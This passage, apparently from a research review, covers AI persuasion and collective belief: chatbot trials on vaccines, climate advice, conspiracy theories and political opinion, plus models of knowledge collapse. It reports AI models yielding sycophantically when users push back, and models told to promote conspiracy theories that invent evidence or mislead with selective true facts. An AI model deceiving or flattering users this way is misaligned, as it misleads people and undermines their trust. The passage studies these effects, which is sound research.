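Li and colleagues also cite evidence that intentions had faded by 45 days, but that evidence comes from a vaccination trial. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) had hesitant parents spend at least three minutes with a chatbot that argued for vaccinating their child against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Compared with no message, the conversations raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100. Among the 930 parents in the first version of the study, the effect had disappeared by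 day 15. The published version covered 1,297 parents, and ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that one of two chatbots still had an effect at day 15, but neither did at day 45.

The effect of ordinary public health text lasted longer. In the first version, the text still raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7.4 points at day 45. But neither the text nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated, so even a lasting change in intention may not lead to action.

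These results don't show that the effects of weekly advice last longer than those of a single conversation. The Beijing researchers measured electricity use while the messages were still arriving, whereas researchers in the other studies followed up weeks after a single conversation. Three months after the dormitory trial, students reported that they had mostly kept up their habits, but nobody had checked their meters. A fair comparison would require meter readings from after the weekly messages stopped.

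### What the adviser takes for granted

Advice on what to do also contains assumptions about what matters. Kunkel and colleagues gave 31 LLMs questions from a national survey on environmental attitudes and compared their answers with those of 2,552 people in Germany. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both emotional concern and general views about the environment, and only four scored below it on both. Following the models' recommendations on heating, power, travel and food would cut a person's greenhouse gas emissions by between less than one tonne and about five tonnes a year, depending on the model.

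A greener score is not necessarily more accurate, because the survey includes questions of values, such as whether everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Someone who asks a chatbot how to save on heating may not expect an answer to such a question to influence the advice.

The models' answers also depended on who was asking. When a user claimed a professional role, such as finance chief or environmental campaigner, the average shift across two ten-point scales was 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can be reasonable for a model to adapt to a user's values, but not to change the facts. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

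A model can also favour its own position, particularly when someone asks what to do. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared how six models responded when users wanted an argument for one side and when they wanted advice on the same question. All six moved towards their own position when giving advice, though by very different amounts. On public policy, some went along with the user, some argued for their own position and some avoided taking a side. People who ask different chatbots about the same carbon tax may therefore get different advice for reasons unrelated to the tax.

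Models also make mistakes about what other people think. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that LLMs tend to overestimate concern about the climate in groups that worry less and underestimate it in groups that worry more. A town that used such predictions instead of a survey would underestimate how much its residents disagree.

A chatbot that gives green answers to a questionnaire may still not support new green policies. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Wynes, Shah and Milardović, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested whether chatbots prefer existing arrangements. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), one of their questions was whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, if pausing reduced the emissions the turbines save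 by 1%. A chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but the same chatbot advised keeping it when it was already policy and the question was whether to repeal it.

The researchers built 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and gave each version to six chatbots. The chatbots supported an existing plan about 70% of the time and an otherwise identical new plan about 34% of the time. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so asking a second one would seldom expose the problem.

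Some preference for existing policy is sensible, because repealing a policy has costs and people have made plans around it. The preference can also help or harm the climate, since it would protect an existing carbon tax as readily as it would block a new one. Wynes and colleagues argue that it harms the climate on balance because current practices produce high emissions.

The evidence is less clear for household decisions. The chatbots showed no strong sign of the bias when recommending recipes or home heating. They were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative, and such a person may already have a charger at home. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both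 countries less often than people were already buying them.

Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. A council can also ask its question twice, once describing the scheme as a proposal and once as if it had been running for years. If the advice changes, it depends on whether the scheme is presented as new, and the council still has to decide whether to adopt the scheme.

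## Does truth give a persuasive AI an advantage?

In the climate experiment, a chatbot strengthened people's intentions to act, but not because they had learned which actions matter most. If an AI can persuade people without teaching them anything, it may be able to persuade them of falsehoods.

One view is that an AI should still be more persuasive when it argues for something true. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. An AI arguing for a falsehood has to use poor evidence or invent some, and people may notice. The opposite view is that people are persuaded by large numbers of apparent facts, which they can't check in the middle of a conversation. If so, an AI arguing for a falsehood should do about as well, or better, since it can invent whatever would be most convincing. AI debate relies on an opponent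 to expose made-up evidence, but most people talk to one chatbot at a time.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut those reasons in conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Psychologists have often explained such beliefs by the emotional needs they meet, which would make evidence useless against them, but Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had never heard evidence that was good and specific enough. Evidence seems to have caused most of the drop, because the chatbot without evidence was much weaker in the later experiment by Costello and colleagues. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*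 reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims they assessed as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

In June 2026, *Science* published a warning about the 2024 paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the rules for screening participants were applied inconsistently in the paper and the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The data cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20%.

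Other trials support the result. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate European team, found a similar effect for conspiracy theories about health. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found one for claims of election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. The conversations also worked on people who thought the AI was a human, according to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), so the AI doesn't need any special authority as a machine.

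In all these studies, however, the AI argued against the conspiracy theory. The studies can't show whether truth made the AI more persuasive, because nobody tried using the same method to argue for the theory.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. In three of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence.

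The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, AI arguing against | Change in belief, AI arguing for | False claims, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

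Without safeguards, the AI raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, and the small difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The standard model promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively. On average, truth gave no detectable advantage to an AI that was free to lie.

People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as less adversarial, and considered it no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so an AI that argued against the theory was also challenging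 their judgement. A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that misled people.

In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. When the AI argued against people's theory, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The misleading AI convinced many people that the theory might be partly true, while the truthful one convinced a smaller number to mostly abandon it. Part of this gap may be due to the scale, because people started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise.

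The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. Afterward, the researchers told people that the AI might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. But this correction came immediately, from an AI that had read the whole conversation and knew the first AI's instructions, whereas people misled by a chatbot at home aren't told that it might have lied.

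### Misleading people with accurate claims

A truth constraint is an instruction to an AI to persuade people using only accurate claims. In the third experiment, with 818 people, it cut the misleading AI's effect from 11.9 to 4.55 points and left the effect of arguing against the theories almost unchanged.

This happened in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was only 64% as effective as the unconstrained standard model, which works out to a rise in belief of between 7 and 8 points. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the overall reduction, and the AI switching sides accounts for the rest. The comparison is between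 separately recruited groups, and the researchers did not preregister this experiment, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

An increase of 7 or 8 points from mostly accurate claims is still substantial. An AI can mislead without stating anything false by choosing which facts to mention, a practice known as paltering. For example, it could truthfully say that the American flag appears to ripple in film of the Moon landing and that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, while leaving out that a rod held the flag up and that copies of the broadcast survive. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of misleading conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

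A fact-checker who goes through such a conversation claim by claim will find little to correct. A useful truth constraint would therefore have to cover the overall impression as well as each sentence, which is much harder to specify and test.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, showed that developers can build something close to this into a model. It tested four leading models from early 2026 that had their ordinary safeguards and were told they could invent evidence.

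| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to do so | Change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. The other three complied and shifted people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had. Making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief in the theory at least as much.

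In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The misleading conversations had much less effect. Claude and Grok increased the share who would post in favour by less than nine points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini made no clear difference.

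People are apparently more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately come to believe. The effect on a group may therefore differ from the sum of the effects on its members. If the posts are a good guide, a town whose residents talk to both kinds of AI could see more posts against the theory even if private belief stays the same on average. But the posts were only an exercise and were never published, and private belief still matters because people vote on it.

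### The number of claims

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes chatbots persuasive more generally. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 LLMs about political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, which included eight strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and supplying facts and evidence.

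Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

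The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the AIs' claims were rated more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the combinations of model, training and instructions estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

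This could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that an AI pushed to make more claims also makes more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their comparison across all conditions gives better support, since inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

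This is fairly good news for someone who wants to inform people, because it suggests that an AI with enough true claims loses little persuasive power by leaving out false ones. It gives less protection against someone who wants to mislead, since people seem to respond to the number of claims whether or not they are true.

### AI against expert persuaders

A person can also present many facts, but more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. People did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The table gives the average shift in opinion relative to a non-political chat.

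| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two of the four experiments did better than the AI's average.

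The AI's one large advantage was that it could write more, and faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and people said they had learned less and found its arguments weaker.

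Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information explains much of the AI's lead, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. By their figures, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. The limits changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

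People were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This supports the view that people respond to apparent facts, so it is risky to rely on an audience to punish a dishonest AI.

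The effect extended beyond survey answers to donations. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with professional canvassers who had experience raising money for charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and conversations with the AI increased it by 21.3p.

But most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect shrank from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

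The contest also suited the AI in some ways. Everything was typed, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not start writing until their partner had replied. They were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A doctor, a friend, or a canvasser on the doorstep might do better.

### When the facts are not yet in

If persuasion depends on facts, an AI should struggle to persuade people in the days after a shocking event, when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, people with conspiratorial views about it either talked to an AI that argued against those views, chatted with an AI about cats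 and dogs, or read a list of 15 checked facts.

Compared with the chat about pets, the conversation reduced people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points out of 100 for both events (472 people for the first and 1,042 for the second). It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. So the AI's effect did not come only from the available facts, although the AI, unlike the fixed list, could fit them to each person's reasons.

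The AI's arguments changed with how much was known about an event. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting the AI used facts and logic less than it did with old conspiracy theories. It put more emphasis on how much was still unknown, asked more questions, and pointed people to reliable sources more often. After Kirk's murder, when more information was available, its methods were closer to those it used with old conspiracy theories. The researchers did not vary the methods at random, so it isn't clear which of them worked.

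Lower confidence is reasonable when nobody knows much, and this kind of caution may improve people's calibration. But some plots are real, and an AI instructed to argue against every suspicion would argue against those too. The experiments didn't test this on a real plot, but they did show that the AI could be confidently wrong. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, it told people that he had not been murdered, probably because its training data ended before the killing. When an AI denies a well-known event, it may strengthen people's suspicion that someone is hiding something.

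The evidence that the caution carries over to later events is weak. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to think that the truth about the second attempt, two months later, would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no such effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. A small drop in other conspiracy beliefs was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to take the second survey.

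### Beyond a single conversation

Nearly all of these results come from paid volunteers who talked to one AI for a few minutes, usually about a subject the researchers had set. They did not hear the other side from an opponent, a friend or a news report. If competing voices cancel out some of the AI's influence, the experiments exaggerate its effect in ordinary life. The experiments could also understate it, if people hear the same false claim from several sources and take the repetition as confirmation.

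The volunteers also could not choose their chatbot. Outside an experiment, people drawn to a theory may look for a chatbot that will support it, and the headline experiments described earlier found that most people picked one on their own political side. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories protects only the people who use that model, and those who most need counter-evidence may never start a conversation with an AI that would supply it. Everyday flattery is a separate problem, because a chatbot can mislead people this way without being instructed to.

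Repeated use might protect people if they learned from experience which AI to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this over five conversations about questions in physics, probability and similar subjects. Some people had an AI that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better, at 38%. True answers were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident in their own answer.

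Such quick feedback is rare in politics, where people may wait years to find out whether a policy worked, and may never agree on the answer. A tool for checking an AI's claims could substitute for that feedback in some cases. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Verification tools made them more sceptical, but that helps only if people become more sceptical of false claims than of true ones.

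## Does relying on the same AI systems narrow what people believe?

When a chatbot misleads one person, friends who heard something different may correct them. This is less likely if the friends asked the same chatbot, because people who share a source tend to make the same mistakes. They may also stop hearing about whatever that source leaves out.

### What copying does to a majority

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why a large group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose people vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. They judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100%. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

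Now suppose some of the 101 copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, while the rest go on judging for themselves.

| Voters who copy the AI | Average voter is right | Majority is right when the AI is right | Majority is right when the AI is wrong | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | over 99% | 81% | 96% |
| 17 | 63% | over 99% | 49% | 90% |
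| 50 | 70% | over 99% | almost never | 80% |

Copying the AI makes each person who does it more accurate but makes the group's majority vote less accurate. If 50 of 101 people copy a wrong answer from the AI, that answer wins if just one of the other 51 makes a mistake. With that many people copying, the majority is right only as often as the AI is, so copying would help this group only if the AI were right more than 98% of the time.

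In a large group of voters who are each right 60% of the time on their own, the majority will still be right when an AI is wrong only if fewer than one in six voters copy it. If a share *s* of the voters copy the wrong answer, the correct votes come from 60% of the others. These votes form a majority only if 0.6 × (1 − *s*) is more than 0.5, so *s* must be less than 1/6. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a general version of this limit, *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is a voter's chance of being right minus their chance of being wrong. Here *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For voters who are right 55% of the time, the limit falls to one in eleven.

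Small groups, however, can do better by copying the AI. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 65% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI. It takes 17 such voters to match the AI. The same AI could therefore help a family or a small committee but harm an electorate.

Real electorates also have less to lose than the theorem implies, because voters already share newspapers, teachers and friends. Karge shows that when people follow a source as accurate as they are, the correlation between any two votes equals the square of the share who follow it. If one in six people follow the source, the correlation is only about 0.03, well below the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters' errors. Forecasting differs from voting, but the comparison suggests that people's judgments are well short of independent even before anyone asks an AI.

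The copying example also assumes that people adopt what the AI tells them. Writers on this subject often treat three claims as one: that AI answers are alike, that people's writing is becoming alike, and that people's beliefs are becoming alike. Each needs its own evidence. As *The convergence paradox* points out, a set of texts can become less varied without any writer's thinking becoming less varied.

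### How alike are AI answers?

Epistemic diversity is the range of different claims about the world in a body of text or a set of AI answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured it in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for 27 LLMs on 155 topics. The topics included general subjects, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and events and public figures from 12 countries. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims with the same meaning.

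Simply counting the groups would overrate a model that makes one claim nearly all the time and others very rarely. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of all claims that fall into one group, and the sum runs over all groups. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and three others make up 5% each, the score is about 1.8, so the answers are less varied than if two claims were equally common.

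Among models released between late 2022 and 2025, diversity rose over time in every family except Qwen, a Chinese family and one of the four. But every system still scored below a baseline of at most 40 top Google results per topic. The most diverse system, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search, so it was about 16% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly puts this figure at 18.7%, which is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5.

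Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. Retrieval, which lets models consult web pages, raised the average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600. But it helped more on topics from some countries, including the United States, India and France, than on topics from others. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied, and the searches were run from the United States.

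The models also drew more on what English speakers have written. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries and the local version significantly more for none. Someone who asks in English about another country's history may therefore miss what people there have written about it.

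The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the smaller models' extra variety may be error. The comparison with search pools hundreds of AI answers and dozens of web pages, so it describes what a population might come across rather than what one person reads.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, counted only valid answers to exclude false claims. In 100 attempts to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. Across several professions, all the models together named 2% to 24% of the people on the relevant lists.

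The models could supply much of the missing variety when asked for it. Ten ordinary requests produced an average of two to four valid names, depending on the model, but models gave many more when the researchers asked for several at once or kept asking for alternatives. Making the models' word choice more random added little variety. Pressing for more names also led some models to give invalid ones (71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid).

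Kirsten and colleagues compared the models with reference lists, so their figures don't show whether people would give more varied answers. People asked for a famous physicist might mostly choose Einstein too. A student who needs only one proof is well served by Euclid's, but Kirsten and colleagues argue that narrowness matters more when users want to explore a subject, or when a very large number of people get the same few examples.

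### Would using several models help?

People can check an AI's answer by asking a second AI, but agreement between AIs is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what independence would imply. Five independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong together only once in 3,125 questions, so a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time. If they shared every error, they would all be wrong once in five questions. A user who sees five matching answers can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

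Real models fall in between. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, which suggests a good deal of overlap. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which people and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent. Someone who checks three chatbots may therefore become more confident than they should.

Disagreement among advisers can be a good sign. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions. A panel that rarely disagrees may be answering easy questions, or its members may be making the same mistakes.

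Using a variety of models might also protect future AI systems, which will learn partly from AI-written text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this with very small models. They divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a model and trained each copy on its own portion. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers mixed together and used to train them again, for ten rounds. After each round, they tested how well the models predicted real text.

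A single model did best for the first few rounds because it had all the data, but it then got worse quickly. Four models had the best average over ten rounds. Mixing in 10% real text each round slowed the decline, and using several models still helped. The advantage grew when the researchers used larger models, but even these had only about 350 million parameters (adjustable values), a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems.

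The models in this simulation differed because they had learned from different text. Chatbots from different companies may not provide the same benefit if they all learn from mostly the same web pages.

### How knowledge could collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, proposed that reliance on AI could shrink the range of knowledge people encounter and pass on, a process he calls knowledge collapse. In his example, reported by The Decoder, someone asks an AI what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy". The answer isn't made up, but someone who hears nothing else may never learn that economists discuss other causes.

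Peterson built a simulation in which knowledge is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges, or tails. It works like this:

1. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn from the full curve, to learn more cheaply from an AI, or not to learn at all.
2. The AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle.
3. The 100 most recent things people have learned make up public knowledge.
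4. People earn more if what they learn brings public knowledge closer to the full curve, and they use the results of earlier rounds to decide which source is worth paying for.
5. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public knowledge to be all there is to know.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the full curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI cost as much as full learning, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price.

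These figures depend on strong assumptions. On a normal bell curve, an AI that covers only what lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean leaves out about 45% of what there is to learn. When Peterson let the AI cover two standard deviations, which leaves out about 5%, the effect was minimal. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails but did not keep shrinking. People who quickly noticed the value of rare ideas went looking for them, which partly offset the AI's price advantage.

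Wright and colleagues measured a rise in diversity, which is encouraging because an AI with a wider range does less damage in Peterson's model. But nobody has worked out where real systems would fall on his curve.

Retrieval may also help less if AI writes more of the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a model's answers became narrower when it retrieved its own earlier writing. Detecting AI-written text would not fully solve this, because a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write up its list in their own words. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

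In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar describe another way knowledge could collapse, which is that people stop contributing to it. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), their model starts from the fact that people who solve their own problems often produce knowledge others can use. A programmer who fixes a rare bug may explain the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum. If an AI fixes the bug, the programmer learns less and posts nothing. Each person is better off, but the public stock of knowledge stops growing and goes out of date.

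In this model, moderately accurate AI can benefit society, but very accurate AI can harm it because people stop learning. If public knowledge falls below a certain level, learning becomes less worthwhile, which reduces public knowledge further. The economists' analysis supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people know would also reduce the risk, without making AI less accurate.

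*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how sharply people cut back their learning when AI improves, which nobody has measured. It also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible. The evidence so far includes a 25% drop in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that programmers as a group know less, since they may be learning the same things elsewhere.

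### Does people's writing become alike?

There is fairly strong evidence that AI makes people's writing more similar. *Who Accommodates Whom?* reviews research that found signs of AI editing in up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024, and a steep rise in words that LLMs favour, such as "delves". However, a shared vocabulary may be harmless, and it matters less than whether people also write about the same things.

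*Reactive Writers* (2026) examined the content of about 1,290 writing sessions in which people wrote with an AI that suggested positive points about the subject, an AI that suggested critical points, or no AI. Those who had AI suggestions covered a narrower and systematically different set of topics.

How people use AI affects how alike their work becomes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study, people wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help. The researchers measured how closely each metaphor resembled others written in the same way, and found that the metaphors became more alike mainly when AI supplied the ideas. Groups of writers from varied language backgrounds still produced more varied metaphors as long as they came up with the ideas themselves. The researchers suggest letting people work with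 AI in their native language and using AI to translate the result.

As with copied votes, something that helps each person can still hurt the group. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) cites earlier research on fiction and product design in which AI made individual work more creative but the collection less varied. A reader choosing one story would benefit from the AI, but an editor who wanted twenty different stories might not.

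AI writing can also mislead people about what others think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph about a political proposal and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and their impressions of the same writer differed systematically between the two versions. A town that invites written comments on a plan could therefore misjudge its residents' views even if AI hasn't changed anyone's mind.

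### Do beliefs follow?

Writing with a biased AI can change what people say they believe. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI that suggested words favouring one side. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

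*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also found, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, that using a biased AI assistant moved people's attitudes closer to its position. The issues included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. If large numbers of people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

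These experiments show that AI suggestions can move opinions, but that doesn't necessarily make opinions more alike. If everyone becomes five points more supportive of a policy, people disagree as much as before. Opinions become more alike only if people far from the AI's position move more than people already close to it. Opinions may move further apart if different groups use AIs that lean in different directions. Most people in the headline experiments chose a chatbot on their own political side. The researchers deliberately biased the writing assistants and measured attitudes soon after a single session, so the results don't show how much ordinary assistants change opinions over years.

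AI could also influence beliefs by changing which issues people think about. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compares this to how news media set the political agenda by making some subjects more prominent. If every chatbot discusses a housing plan in terms of cost, residents may reach different conclusions about the cost, but few may consider noise or shade. The narrower range of topics in *Reactive Writers* fits this concern, but it is evidence of what people wrote, not of what they later thought.

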